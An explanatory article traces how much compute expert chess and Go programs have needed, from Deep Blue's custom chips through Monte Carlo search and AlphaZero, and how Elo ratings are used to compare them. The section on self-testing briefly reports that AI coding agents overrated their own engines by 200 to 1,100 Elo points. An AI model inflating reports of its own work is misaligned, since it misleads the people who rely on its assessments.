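# How much compute expert chess and Go have needed, from Deep Blue to self-play neural networks

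## How game programs use compute

For decades, researchers in computer chess and computer Go aimed to write programs that could beat the best human players. In chess that happened in May 1997, when IBM's machine Deep Blue won a six-game match against the world champion, Garry Kasparov. In Go it took until March 2016, when DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's strongest professionals, by four games to one. *Learning to Play* (Plaat, 2020), a textbook on the methods behind both wins, describes how researchers abandoned long-held ideas about search and evaluation between the two.

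Those methods need very different amounts of compute, meaning the number of elementary operations a computer performs, either in total or per second. They can be compared by how many operations a program needs to play at a fixed strength, usually that of the best human. In chess, that is about 2,850 on the Elo scale, a rating system in which the gap between two players' ratings predicts the score between them. If a new program reaches 2,850 with a thousandth of the operations an older one needed, it is a thousand times more efficient at that strength, whether or not chips have become faster.

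### The game tree

A program chooses a move by working out what could follow each legal move. The possibilities form a tree. The current position is the root, and each legal move leads to a new position, which branches again. A position that the program visits is called a node, and one turn by one player is called a ply.

Suppose that each player always has 10 moves to choose from. There are then 10 possible positions after one turn, 100 after two, 1,000 after three, 10,000 after four and 1,000,000 after six. Thompson, Ge and Manso (2022) use this example in *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power* to show how much more work a program must do to look further ahead. Here, looking two more turns ahead always takes a hundred times the work. In general, a tree with *w* moves per turn and a depth of *d* turns ends in *w*^*d* positions.

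A typical middlegame chess position has around 35 possible moves, so searching every line leads to about 1.8 billion final positions at six plies and about 2.3 trillion at eight. At Deep Blue's speed of some 200 million positions a second, these searches would take about nine seconds and about three hours. Searching every line to the end of the game is infeasible. Plaat puts the number of possible chess positions at about 10^47, and a program that spent one nanosecond on each would need 10^38 seconds to visit them all.

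The growth of the tree helps explain why playing strength rises so slowly with compute. Thompson and colleagues gathered records of chess programs going back to 1957 and of Go programs since 1990, and found that ten times the compute was associated with about 242 more Elo points in chess and 246 in Go. These are correlations across programs of different ages. Newer programs ran on faster machines and also used better methods, so comparing strength with compute alone attributes some of the gains from better methods to hardware. Researchers can separate the two effects by running an old and a new program on the same computer, or by finding the smallest computer on which the new program matches the old one's strength.

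### Searching and evaluating

A program cannot search to the end of the game, so it has to stop early and estimate who is winning. In *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess*, Shannon (1950) proposed an approximate scoring formula for the positions where the search stops. Programs have since divided their compute between searching the tree and evaluating the positions in it.

The part that scores a position without searching further is the evaluation function. In its hand-written form it is a weighted sum,

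*h* = *c*₁*f*₁ + *c*₂*f*₂ + … + *c*ₙ*f*ₙ,

where each *f* measures a feature such as material (the pieces each side has left), mobility or the safety of the king, and each *c* is the weight of that feature. Regan, in *Rating Computer Science Via Chess*, gives typical piece values in hundredths of a pawn: 300 to 350 for a knight or bishop, around 500 for a rook, and between 850 and 1,000 for a queen.

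Searching positions and evaluating them share the same limited number of operations. If a better evaluation function takes ten times as long to compute, the program visits a tenth as many positions, which reduces the search depth by one ply in a tree with ten moves per position. The change is worthwhile only if the better evaluation improves play more than the lost ply weakens it. Designers face a similar choice within the search. Shannon distinguished "Type A" programs, which try every move, from "Type B" programs, which follow up only the promising ones.

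### Three ways to search

Deep Blue beat Kasparov using alpha-beta search with a hand-written evaluation function. Alpha-beta starts from minimax, which assumes that each side picks the move that is best for itself, and skips branches that cannot change the choice of move. Suppose the program has found that move A guarantees a score of 3, then finds that the opponent has a reply to move B that holds the score to 2. It can drop B without checking the remaining replies, because they could only make B worse. If the program tries the best moves first, the number of final positions falls from *w*^*d* to roughly the square root of that, so the same effort reaches about twice the depth. By the formula in Plaat's book, the ten-move tree at six plies then requires 1,999 final positions instead of a million. To order moves well, programs search to one ply, then two, then three, each time starting with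 the best moves from the previous round. Regan estimates that in chess, with 30 to 40 legal moves, these cutoffs alone reduce the effective number of branches per ply to about 6. Late-move reduction, which searches less promising moves less deeply, brings the number under 2, but it can make the program overlook a strong move that seemed unlikely. Ten extra plies multiply the work by about 60 million at a factor of 6, and by about 1,000 at a factor of 2.

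Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS), which the computer scientist Rémi Coulom introduced in 2006, grows its tree one position at a time instead of covering every move. It repeats four steps. The program walks down the tree from the current position, choosing at each node the move most worth trying. It adds a new position at the bottom. It plays the game out from there, originally with random moves, until one side has won. Then it updates the count of visits and wins at every node on the path. Each pass is called a playout, and a typical search runs 1,000 to 10,000 of them. A common rule for choosing a move adds the move's win rate so far to a bonus, *C*√(ln *n* / *n*ⱼ), where *n* is the number of visits to the parent position, *n*ⱼ the number of visits to the move, and *C* a constant that sets how much the program explores. After two playouts, with *C* = 1, a move that won its only trial scores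 1.83 and a move that lost its only trial scores 0.83. The program therefore tries the winning move again, but the other move's bonus rises slowly with each playout that skips it. The work in a playout grows with the length of the game rather than exponentially with depth, and nobody has to write an evaluation function.

Network-guided search keeps the MCTS tree but replaces the random games with neural networks. A policy network gives the likely good moves in a position, and a value network gives the expected result. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes AlphaZero, a DeepMind program for chess, Go and shogi (Japanese chess) that uses a single network for both outputs. On each pass down the tree, AlphaZero favors moves that the network rates as probable, that have led to good positions and that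 it has seldom visited. When it reaches a new position, it runs the network and sends the resulting value back up the tree instead of playing out a game. Such a program visits few positions but does a lot of arithmetic at each one.

### Training compute and playing compute

A neural network starts with random parameters and is useless until training adjusts them, so a program that relies on one needs compute for both training and play. Training compute is the total number of operations used, once, to produce the learned parameters, including those used to generate the games or labels the network learns from. Playing compute is the number of operations used to choose one move in a game.

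AlphaZero needed far more hardware to train than to play. It learned by playing games against itself, with a search before every move. Training then adjusted the network to better predict the results of those games and the moves the search had ranked highest. Silver and colleagues used 5,000 TPUs (Google's processors for neural-network arithmetic) to generate the games and 64 TPUs of a newer generation to train the networks. The finished program ran on four TPUs in its matches.

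A hand-written alpha-beta program, by contrast, uses little or no compute for training but searches heavily at every move. Its knowledge came from people. Deep Blue's makers used a database of master games to tune its evaluation weights, but Plaat also notes that they spent years refining the evaluation function. Counts of operations leave out that labour, so comparing training compute alone understates what it took to build the older programs.

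Within limits, more training can make up for less search during play, and more search can make up for less training. In *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, Jones (2021) trained about 200 AlphaZero-style networks of different sizes to play Hex, a game in which each player tries to connect two sides of the board, and then varied the search during play from 1 to 512 nodes. On a 9×9 board, each tenfold increase in training compute reduced the search needed for the same strength by a factor of about 15, down to the minimum of one node. Jones's explanation is that search during a game has to find a good move in only one position, whereas training has to prepare the network for every position that may arise. Hex on a 9×9 board is small enough for another program to play perfectly, so the factor of 15 should not be applied to chess or Go.

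Whether the compute used for training or for choosing moves matters more depends on how much the program will play. The same amount of training adds far less compute per move to a program that will choose billions of moves than to one trained for a single match.

### Nodes, instructions and FLOP

Chess programmers usually report nodes per second. Computer engineers count instructions, the basic commands of an ordinary processor, such as adding or comparing two whole numbers. The usual unit for neural networks is the floating-point operation (FLOP), such as one addition or multiplication of numbers that may have a fractional part.

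There is no fixed conversion between positions searched and operations performed. When AlphaZero played the alpha-beta program Stockfish in 2017, it searched 80 thousand positions a second, while Stockfish searched 70 million, about 875 times as many. But AlphaZero evaluated positions with a deep neural network, and Stockfish used a weighted sum of hand-written features, so the position counts cannot show which program performed more operations.

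Instructions can't be converted neatly into FLOP either. Regan describes how chess programs store the locations of pieces as 64-bit integers, with one bit per square, and can update a rook's range along a rank in two machine cycles. This useful work involves no floating-point arithmetic, so it would add nothing to a FLOP count. Custom chips complicate the conversion further, because a circuit built for chess can do in one step what takes an ordinary processor many instructions.

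Thompson and colleagues measured chess compute in positions per second and Go compute in billions of FLOP per second, so their two very similar Elo figures are based on different units. To compare the hardware of Deep Blue and AlphaGo, they counted each modern chip as 16 processors. By that count, AlphaGo had about 75 times as many processors as Deep Blue, each about 100 times better, giving it about 7,500 times the computing power. They concede that a single TPU contains around 65,000 multiplying units, which would make their estimate too low.

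The number of positions a program searches per move also depends on how much time it has. At three minutes a move, a normal tournament pace, Deep Blue's 200 million positions a second come to 36 billion per move. Against AlphaZero, Stockfish had one minute a move and searched 70 million positions a second, or 4.2 billion per move.

### Why chess methods failed in Go

Go programmers at first copied the design of chess programs, but their programs stayed at amateur level, partly because Go has many more possible moves. After one move by each side, a chess game can be in any of 400 positions and a Go game in any of about 130,000. Later in the game, a Go player still has around 200 choices per turn, so looking ahead two moves by each side produces about 1.6 billion positions, compared with 1.5 million in chess. Programmers responded by searching only a short list of likely moves, but these lists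 left out too many good ones.

Evaluating positions was at least as much of an obstacle. In chess, counting the pieces gives a decent first guess at who is ahead, and a few plies of search will catch a sudden change such as the loss of a queen. Go has no comparable count, because the players compete for territory, strong players seldom capture stones, and a stone may influence the far side of the board until the end of the game. Early programs estimated territory with procedures that were much slower than the table look-ups of chess programs and gave less reliable scores. The reference page *Alpha Beta* quotes John McCarthy, one of the founders of artificial intelligence: "The ideas that work for chess are inadequate for go." Faster computers alone helped little, since without cutoffs, searching one ply deeper in Go takes about 200 times as much work. MCTS avoided both difficulties by sampling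 moves and using the results of finished games to score positions.

### Nine cases since 1997

- **1997:** Deep Blue beats Kasparov with custom chess chips.
- **2006–2009:** Deep Fritz beats the world champion Vladimir Kramnik on a PC, and Pocket Fritz brings play of that class to a phone.
- **2006 onwards:** MCTS lifts Go programs from middling to strong amateur level.
- **2016–2017:** AlphaGo defeats Lee Sedol, and its successor AlphaGo Zero learns Go without human games.
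- **2017:** AlphaZero defeats Stockfish at chess.
- **2019 onwards:** KataGo and other projects make self-play training cheaper.
- **2020:** Stockfish adopts a small neural network as its evaluation function.
- **2020–2021:** Experimenters run old chess programs on new computers to separate software gains from hardware gains.
- **2024:** A transformer, the type of network behind language models, plays strong chess without search.

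## Elo ratings as a measure of fixed strength

To compare compute at a fixed strength, researchers need to know when two programs are equally strong, even if they never played each other and ran on computers built decades apart. In chess, researchers nearly always use Elo ratings, which the World Chess Federation (FIDE) adopted for human players in 1971. The ratings predict results well among players who often play each other, but less reliably between groups that rarely or never do, and comparisons across 25 years involve several such groups.

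### From rating gaps to scores

A player rated *x* points above an opponent should score, on average, the fraction

*p* = 1 / (1 + 10^(−*x*/400))

of the points, with one point for a win and half a point for a draw. Equal players each expect 50%. For a gap of 100 points, 10^(−0.25) is about 0.56, so the stronger player should score 1/1.56, or 64%. For 400 points the result is 1/1.1, or 91%. For 1,129 points it is 99.85%, which leaves the weaker player about one point in every 665 games.

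The last gap comes from *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware*, a post on how far Rebel 6.0, a strong program of the 1990s, had fallen behind modern ones. Rebel had a rating of 2,415 on a 90 MHz Pentium, and Stockfish 13 had 3,544. The post gives the expected result as one draw in 2,199 games, but the standard formula predicts a draw about every 333 games if the weaker program never wins. When they played on a modern computer, Stockfish won all 1,000 games.

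When one program wins every game, the result sets only a lower limit on the rating gap. If Rebel had drawn one of the 1,000 games, the formula would have put it 1,320 points behind, and a second draw would have cut the gap to 1,200. Rating lists avoid this problem by linking programs far apart in strength through many others in between, but each link adds some error.

### Rating pools

The Elo formula uses only differences between ratings, so adding 500 points to every player would leave its predictions unchanged. Whoever compiles a rating list must therefore choose a reference point. Chess Engines Diary (2025) fixed the program Critter 1.6a at 3,230 and calculated the other ratings from there, while the hobby list SCCT (2021) fixed Shredder 13 at 3,275. A rating of 3,500 has meaning only relative to the pool of players whose games produced it.

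FIDE maintains the rating pool for human players. A grandmaster needs a rating of 2,500 on its scale, and the highest rating Regan records is Magnus Carlsen's 2,882 in May 2014. FIDE's ratings also depend on the speed of play, and it publishes separate lists for rapid and blitz chess (FIDE, 2026). Online servers have their own pools, including the Lichess blitz pool in which DeepMind rated its chess transformer.

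Engines, as chess players call their programs, play in several other pools, which volunteers maintain:

- **CCRL** (Computer Chess Rating Lists) runs several lists. In its main one, programs have 15 minutes for every 40 moves, adjusted to the speed of one reference processor, an Intel i7-4770K.
- **SSDF** (the Swedish Chess Computer Association) allows two hours for the first 40 moves, eight times as long. Its results go back to 2 MHz machines from 1984, and each program is rated together with the hardware it ran on.
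- **CEGT** (Chess Engine Grand Tournament) is another long-running series of engine lists, including a fast one at 40 moves in four minutes.

*How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* (Dionisopoulos, Majamaki and Ammanabrolu, 2026) reports that on 19 April 2026, CCRL's main list rated Stockfish at 3,652 and Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program modelled on AlphaZero, at 3,444. The 208-point gap gives Stockfish an expected score of 77% against Leela.

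Ratings differ on other lists. *PAWN* (Tang, Davulcu and colleagues, 2026) gives Stockfish 18 a rating of 3,692. In *CCRL Rating Lists and Statistics (5th September 2026)*, Banks (2026) reports 3,829 for the same version on CCRL's list for Chess324, a variant with altered starting positions, and 4,093 on its list for Fischer random chess, which shuffles the pieces behind the pawns. The lists have different opponents, openings and time limits, and each has its own zero point, so the gap of about 400 points between the lowest and highest ratings does not mean that Stockfish 18 became that much stronger.

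Even the differences between programs vary from list to list. On the FRC list, a version of Leela running on a graphics card was 13 points behind Stockfish 18, with an error of 21 points either way. Another engine, Reckless, was 8 points ahead of Stockfish there and 7 points behind it at Chess324. Ratings also shift as the pool changes. *The latest CCRL Rating Lists and Statistics (14th March)* (2026) lists Stockfish 18 at 4,103 on the FRC list, 10 points above its September figure, though this change is within the stated errors. Banks advises readers to consult several lists before judging an engine.

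### Self-testing

Stockfish's developers test new versions of the program against old ones. In these tests, Stockfish 13 was rated 631 points above Stockfish 3, but on CCRL, where both versions played many other engines, the difference was 379. By the Elo formula, Stockfish 13 should score 97% against Stockfish 3 if the difference is 631 points and 90% if it is 379.

A likely reason is that two versions of one program share much of their code and so make many of the same mistakes. If the newer version searches slightly deeper in positions that both misjudge, it can win games it would not win against an opponent with different weaknesses.

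The choice of rating figure greatly affects the compute estimate. Thompson and colleagues found an average gain in chess of 242 points for every tenfold increase in compute. At that rate, 631 points correspond to a factor of about 400 in compute, and 379 points to a factor of about 37. A direct test of the two versions, described in a later section, gave a result near the lower figure.

Self-testing can also fail because of poor measurement. In *Do programming languages still matter to your AI coding agent teammate?*, Acher and Jézéquel (2026) had AI coding agents write 34 chess engines in 17 programming languages. The agents rated their engines 200 to about 1,100 points higher than the engines earned in independent tests. The agents had played too few games against each opponent and given the engines too little time to search to a reliable depth.

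### Changes of hardware and method

The best rating on the Swedish list rose fairly steadily from 1985 to 2007, by about 50 points a year, then jumped in 2008. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in chess AI* counts the jump as about four years of progress at once, the most notable break in the series between 1984 and 2018.

Ratings on the Swedish list jumped when its testers replaced their 1.2 GHz Athlon computers with four-core 2.4 GHz machines and, at the same time, a new program, Deep Rybka 3, took the lead. Grace (2013), in *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains*, separated the two effects by looking at two other rating lists, CCRL and CEGT. Their ratings also jumped when the new Rybka appeared, although neither had changed its hardware, so part of the gain came from better software. The new machines added 120 points to the average program's rating on the Swedish list, which is roughly the difference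 between the jump there and the jumps on the other lists.

Grace also tried to divide up the 120-point jump. Results on CCRL suggested 30 to 60 points for each doubling of the number of processors and about 30 for the move from 32-bit to 64-bit software. This left 0 to 30 points for doubling the processor speed, whereas chess programmers' rule of thumb was 60. Attributing the whole jump to better software would overstate the software gain, but the hardware's share is uncertain.

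Some jumps in ratings involve no change in playing strength. At the start of 2012, the top programs on CEGT's fast list all lost around 200 points at once. The programs of 2011 were still available and could not have become weaker, so Grace concludes that the list's compilers had probably adjusted their methods. Comparing a rating from 2011 with one from 2012 would therefore wrongly suggest that the top programs had declined.

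### Draws and thinking time

Draws make the gaps between the best programs look small. Schröder's *Stockfish 18 for STC Rating List* reports the results of 27,000 fast games by Stockfish 18, including 3,000 against Stockfish 15. The newer version won 916 of these 3,000, lost 142 and drew 1,942. It won more than six times as often as it lost, yet it scored only 63%, which corresponds to a gap of 92 Elo points. Counting only the decisive games would give a gap of about 324 points.

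Stockfish's developers reported a similar contrast for version 17, which gained at most 46 Elo points over version 16 but won up to 4.5 times as many game pairs as it lost.

Regan explains why draws may limit how high chess ratings can go. Suppose an engine rated 3,650 could draw half its games against any opponent. The opponent would score at most 75%, which corresponds to a 191-point advantage under the Elo formula, so even a perfect player could earn a rating of no more than 3,841 against it. Regan expects Go ratings to be able to rise further, since games are longer and a tiny margin separates a win from a loss.

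Longer thinking time tends to narrow the rating gaps between engines further, because engines make fewer losing mistakes and draw more often. One contributor to the forum thread *what is the rating of engines when you do not count draws?* recommends rating engines on wins and losses alone, partly because Elo gains shrink with longer time limits. A gain measured in games played at a few seconds per move may be much smaller at tournament speed.

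For this reason, compute comparisons are easier to interpret around 2,850 Elo than at the top of today's rating lists, where a program that uses compute much more efficiently might gain only a few points.

### Engines and human champions

Placing an engine directly on the human rating scale would require many games between it and people. Regan puts the number of games in all notable human-computer matches over 40 years in the low hundreds, with at most a dozen for any major version of a program. Games between engines, however many are played, do not link engine ratings to human ratings.

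More matches would now add little. If CCRL's scale matched FIDE's, Carlsen at his peak would be 770 points below Stockfish's April 2026 rating and could expect to score about one point in 85 games. He would probably lose every game of a normal-length match, and that result, like Rebel's 1,000 losses, would show only that the gap was large.

Deep Blue played a champion at roughly its own level, but for only six games. Its 3½ to 2½ win over Kasparov in 1997 corresponds to a rating 58 Elo points above his. If it had lost the last game instead of winning it, the same formula would have put it 58 points below him.

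Regan estimates ratings from the quality of a player's moves. He compares them with the analysis of a strong engine, Rybka 3, and finds the human rating at which players typically make errors of the same size. Deep Blue's 205 analysed moves from its match with Kasparov give a rating of 2,850, plus or minus 190. Kasparov's moves in the same games give only 2,585, plus or minus 260, although his official rating at the time was 2,795. Regan warns that the method really measures similarity to Rybka 3. A 1998 chart by the roboticist Hans Moravec puts Deep Blue lower, between 2,700 and 2,750.

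### Go ranks and a limit of any single number

Amateur Go players use ranks instead of Elo ratings. Kyu grades count down to 1 kyu as players improve, and dan grades then count up from 1. A difference of one rank corresponds to one handicap stone, an extra stone that the weaker player receives at the start.

Converting ranks to Elo requires an assumption about how often the stronger player wins without a handicap. The Go server KGS, where many programs earned their ranks, assumes that a player one rank higher wins about 70% of games among weaker amateurs and 79% from 2 dan upwards. By the Elo formula, a rank is then worth about 148 points at the lower levels and 226 at the higher ones, so a gain of five ranks could be worth from 740 to 1,130 points. Grace found that doubling a Go program's computing power added around 100 points in the middle of the range. At that rate, the 390-point uncertainty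 corresponds to a factor of about 15 in compute. The conversion does not apply to professional dan grades, which are a separate scale with much smaller steps.

David Fotland, who wrote the program The Many Faces of Go, warned Grace's readers that estimates from before programs joined KGS are poor, because programs seldom entered human tournaments. Programs on KGS could run on any hardware, and their operators often used better machines for important competitions.

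Go has also produced the clearest case of ratings failing to predict a result. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave et al., 2022) describes a program trained solely to beat KataGo, an open-source program that plays far above human level. Human amateurs could easily beat the new program, yet it won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings. It led KataGo to form a ring of stones and then captured the ring, a threat that KataGo did not detect until too late. Human experts learned to use the same trick without a computer's help.

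No set of Elo ratings can fit these results. The attacking program's 97% score against KataGo would put it about 600 points above KataGo, but amateurs far weaker than KataGo beat the attacker. In 2024, Tseng, McLean and colleagues tested three defences in *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?*: training on positions built around the attack, repeated training against new attackers, and a different type of network. Newly trained attackers beat all three. A Go program can therefore have champion strength against opponents who play normally and still lose to someone who knows its weakness.

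### The error in "the same strength"

When two chess programs are on the same list, with the same hardware and thousands of games each, the error in comparing them is usually a few tens of Elo points. Fifty points correspond to a factor of 1.6 in compute at the rate Thompson and colleagues found, or 1.8 at 60 points per doubling. For a claim that a modern program matches Deep Blue or the Kasparov of 1997, an error of about 200 points either way is more realistic, because few games connect the human and engine pools and Regan's interval is wide. At the same two rates, 200 points correspond to a factor of about 7 or 10 in compute, and the factor is larger where each doubling adds fewer points. An error of that size could account for all of a fivefold saving in compute, but not for a thousandfold saving across 25 years.

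## Deep Blue, 1997

Deep Blue was an IBM supercomputer with 480 chips that could only play chess. Its general-purpose processors ran the first part of each search, and the chips ran the rest. Feng-hsiung Hsu designed the chips and explains how they worked in *IBM's Deep Blue Chess Grandmaster Chips* (1999). The machine grew out of a project he had started as a graduate student in 1985.

### The hardware

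The supercomputer, an RS/6000 SP, consisted of 30 workstations on a fast network, each controlling 16 chess chips. According to the Computer History Museum's *Deep Blue custom chess chip, version 2*, each chip had 1.5 million transistors, a quarter as many as a Pentium II, and ran at 24 MHz. It needed about ten clock cycles per position, so it could search 2 to 2.5 million positions a second.

At full speed, Deep Blue's 480 chess chips would have searched about a billion positions a second. The whole machine averaged only about 200 million, according to Hsu's conference slides, *Designing a Single Chip Chess Grandmaster While Knowing Nothing About Chess*. Hsu thought more work on the software could have made the machine two to four times faster, but the team spent the time on chess knowledge.

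IBM's web page *Deep Blue* gives slightly different hardware figures of 32 processors and 11.38 billion FLOP per second. The FLOP figure presumably leaves out the chess chips, which scored positions with look-up tables and simple adders.

### How it chose a move

In a 12-ply search, one workstation searched the first four plies in software, which produced about a thousand positions. All 30 workstations then searched those positions four plies deeper, also in software, multiplying the number by another thousand. The chips searched the last four plies. Software therefore covered two-thirds of the depth but less than 1% of the positions.

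Each chip had a grid of 64 circuits, one per square, with wires between them that followed the moves of the pieces. To find a capture, the chip first sent signals from the pieces of the side to move along their lines of attack and selected the most valuable enemy piece that a signal reached. It then sent signals back from that piece's square along the same lines and selected the least valuable attacker. The chip therefore tried a pawn capturing a queen before a queen capturing a pawn. Alpha-beta search depends on trying good moves early, and this order was a quick way to approximate that. The circuits processed all possible captures at once to produce a single move, which would be wasteful in software but took no extra time in hardware.

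While one part of the chip generated moves, another evaluated the position in two stages. The first stage took one clock cycle to add up the values of the pieces on their squares and check a few endgame features, such as whether a king could catch an enemy pawn before it became a queen. If the result was clearly too good or too bad for finer details to matter, the chip skipped the second stage. Otherwise, it spent 11 cycles scanning the board column by column for features such as pawn structure, pins and trapped pieces.

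The second stage could be very detailed. For a king that had not yet castled, the chip scored how safe it would be after castling on each side and how safe it would be if it stayed in the center. It then combined the three scores according to how easy castling would be and which place was safest. At realistic search depths, only about 15% of positions needed this stage, because a search that tries every move reaches many positions in which one side has blundered. In a typical 12-ply search of this kind, 60% to 90% of positions are unbalanced by more than a pawn.

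Stopping every line at the same depth causes errors. If the last move captures a knight, the program may count the knight as won even though the opponent can recapture on the next move. The chips therefore kept searching captures and some checks until the position was quiet. This quiescence search typically visits two to four times as many positions. In an early experiment that Hsu cites, it was worth as much as four extra plies of ordinary search, which can multiply the number of positions by a thousand. Quiescence search therefore reduced the positions needed for the same strength by a factor of roughly 250 to 500, although all the leading programs already used it by Deep Blue's time.

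The software extended some lines much further. One of its methods, singular extension, searches deeper wherever a player has only one good reply. For example, a side about to lose a trapped bishop may have fewer and fewer useful moves, so the program follows the line until the bishop is captured. In the 1997 match, Deep Blue searched such forcing lines to about 40 plies and ordinary lines to about 12. Hsu also wanted to run the full set of extensions on the chips, but judged this too risky in the time available.

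Deep Blue used stored knowledge instead of search in some positions. *Deep Blue System Overview* (Hsu, Campbell and Hoane, 1995) describes an opening book built from 300,000 games, keeping only frequent moves that had led to good results. The software also looked up the exact result of endgames with five pieces, and the final chips contained small tables for a few common endings, such as king and pawn against king. Campbell, Hoane and Hsu (2001) name the use of a grandmaster game database as one of five factors in the machine's success.

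### What one chip replaced

Hsu estimated that an ordinary computer would need up to 40,000 instructions to do a chip's work on one position. At that rate, one chip matched a computer running about 100 billion instructions a second, and the whole machine at its sustained speed matched one running 8 trillion.

His other estimates are lower. The conference slides give 25 to 100 billion instructions a second per chip, or 10,000 to 40,000 per position. In 1995, Hsu and colleagues had assumed only 2,000 to 3,000 per position. The final chip had about 50% more transistors than the one they described then, which may explain part of the increase. But the 8 trillion figure is probably too high, because it assumes that every position needed 40,000 instructions, and few positions went through the long second stage of evaluation. With 2,000 instructions per position, the total would be 0.4 trillion.

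These figures are all estimates of the computation needed to reproduce the chip's work in software. A programmer aiming for equally strong play would choose different methods and could use far fewer instructions.

### How far it relied on brute force

In computer chess, "brute force" means searching nearly every move as deeply as possible, with little judgement about which moves deserve attention. Deep Blue did this on an enormous scale, but it also searched forcing lines more deeply than others, and its chips could drop irrelevant moves in the last few plies.

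Deep Blue's evaluation function was also elaborate. Hsu put chess knowledge ahead of speed when he designed the final chip. The chip stored 768 values, one for each of the 12 kinds of piece on each of the 64 squares, and the second stage of evaluation used more than 40 other small memories. Deep Thought, the team's late-1980s machine, had only about 120 adjustable parameters. The grandmaster Joel Benjamin suggested improvements to Deep Blue's evaluation, and the team changed some of the weights between games in 1997.

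In early 1997, a hardware fault slowed a single Deep Blue chip to 7% to 14% of its normal speed, about as fast as the best commercial program on a 180 MHz Pentium Pro. The team played it against two of the top commercial programs on such a PC, and it won all ten games. After another 30 games, some with more chips, the total score was 38 out of 40, which Hsu converts to a lead of 300 to 500 rating points.

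Searching more positions cannot explain the ten wins. But the wins do not show that the chip used less compute, because it did far more work on each position. Even at 7% of its normal speed, it did the equivalent of 1.4 billion instructions a second, counting each position as 10,000 instructions. That was more than the PC could execute. Hsu also warned that the 40-game score was weak evidence of general strength, because the chips had repeatedly exploited the same weaknesses in the commercial programs.

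### From ChipTest to Deep Blue

The first machine in the series, ChipTest, used a move-generating chip that Hsu had designed in six months at Carnegie Mellon University. *A Grandmaster Chess Machine* (Hsu, Anantharaman and colleagues, 1990) put the value of ChipTest's parts at no more than $1,000. In 1987 ChipTest won the North American computer chess championship, beating Cray Blitz, a supercomputer program that had searched about 100,000 positions a second the year before.

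Its successor, Deep Thought, beat Bent Larsen in 1988, the first time a computer had defeated a grandmaster in a tournament game. IBM hired Hsu and his colleague Murray Campbell the next year. The company's machines reached 100 million positions a second by the first match with Kasparov in 1996, according to the *Byte* article *So IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov*.

| Machine | Positions per second | Rating or result |
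|---|---|---|
| ChipTest, 1987 | 400,000–500,000 | North American computer champion |
| Deep Thought, 1988–1990 | 700,000–750,000 | 2,552 on the US Chess Federation's scale |
| Deep Thought 2, by 1995 | 3–5 million | Close to 2,600 on the international scale |
| Deep Blue, 1996 | About 100 million | Lost 4–2 to Kasparov |
| Deep Blue, 1997 | About 200 million | Beat Kasparov 3½–2½ |

### The 200-point rule

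The team planned these speed increases using the rule that each extra ply of search adds about 200 rating points. The rule came from Belle, a chess machine that Joe Condon and Ken Thompson built at Bell Laboratories. Ken Thompson had Belle play against itself at different search depths and found this gain at the shallow ones. An extra ply takes about six times as much search, so the rule implies 77 points for each doubling of speed and 257 for each tenfold increase. The second figure is close to the 242 points that Thompson, Ge and Manso later found across decades of chess programs.

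Belle's gains began to shrink when it searched beyond eight plies, and self-play can exaggerate differences between versions of a program. But Hsu and colleagues reported that games against other machines and people had confirmed the 200-point figure, and that faster machines had not shown the expected decline in gains.

Kasparov easily beat an experimental version of Deep Thought in 1989. The team estimated that the machine was 350 rating points weaker than he was, and added 200 points because he had studied its games and could prepare for its weaknesses. To make up the 550 points, they needed to search about three plies (moves by one player) deeper. Each extra ply required six times the speed, so three required 6 × 6 × 6 = 216 times. Deep Thought searched about 700,000 positions a second, so the target was about 150 million positions a second.

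Their 1990 article was more optimistic, predicting that a machine a thousand times faster than Deep Thought would play at a rating of 3,400, about 500 points above Kasparov's record, and might beat him as soon as 1992. By contrast, Hans Berliner, who led the rival Hitech project at Carnegie Mellon, and his colleagues argued from their own self-play experiments that deeper search without more chess knowledge would not produce a world champion in the foreseeable future. Regan judges that Deep Blue fell between the two predictions.

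The final machine was about 286 times faster than Deep Thought. By the rule, this speedup was worth 3.2 plies, or about 630 points. That would put Deep Blue 280 points above Kasparov if the original gap was 350, and 80 points above him if it was 550. The 1997 score corresponds to a lead of 58 points, so the rule fits well only if the gap includes the 200 points for Kasparov's preparation, which were a guess. The calculation also ignores the improved evaluation, so the close match is weak evidence that speed alone produced the gain.

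### The two matches with Kasparov

Kasparov and Deep Blue were level after four games of the 1996 match. By then Kasparov had found the machine's weaknesses, and he won the last two games easily. Hsu blamed the loss on gaps in the machine's chess knowledge and revised the chip before the rematch. The new version could generate attacking moves directly and detect when a position was about to repeat, which matters because a player can claim a draw when a position occurs for the third time.

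Deep Blue's score rose from two points out of six in 1996 to three and a half in the rematch, equivalent to moving from 120 Elo points below Kasparov to 58 above. By the rule, doubling the speed would account for 77 points of this 178-point swing. The two matches are far too short to show whether the new chess knowledge accounts for the other 101. Regan estimated from the quality of the moves that the 1996 machine, at 2,915 plus or minus 200, was slightly stronger than the 1997 machine.

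Chance could easily have decided a match of this length. If two players are equally strong and draw half their games, each has a 39% chance of winning a six-game match. With a similar share of draws, a player 100 Elo points weaker than the opponent would still win the match about one time in ten.

Hsu calculated a performance rating of about 2,875 for Deep Blue but advised against taking it too seriously. He also had evidence from Deep Blue Jr., a smaller version that ran on a single workstation. It outscored grandmasters by more than three to one, which put its rating above 2,700, although the games were private and the grandmasters worked on the project. *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)*, a later comparison of chess programs and hardware, rates Deep Blue at 2,900, a figure it describes as chosen "a bit arbitrarily".

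The 1997 match showed that a computer could compete with the best human player at tournament speed. It did not show that the computer was the stronger player, and the 1997 version of Deep Blue played no games outside the match. AI Impacts nevertheless treats the match as the point when chess programs became superhuman.

Hsu expected the next advance to come from better chess chips. In 1999 he was starting a company to make one for consumers, and he thought it might let a desktop computer beat the world champion as early as 2000. He estimated that a newer manufacturing process and a new design could raise a single chip's speed to about 30 million positions a second.

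## Champion-level chess on PCs, phones and older processors

After Deep Blue, the next programs to match a world champion ran on ordinary processors, and twelve years after its win, a program running on a phone was beating grandmasters. Later experiments suggest that a mid-1990s home computer running modern software could have matched Kasparov.

### Deep Fritz against Kramnik

In October 2002, Vladimir Kramnik, who had taken the world title from Kasparov, drew an eight-game match 4–4 in Bahrain against Deep Fritz, a program from the German company ChessBase. Deep Fritz ran on eight 900 MHz Pentium III processors and, according to ChessBase, searched around three million positions a second, 1.5% of Deep Blue's speed.

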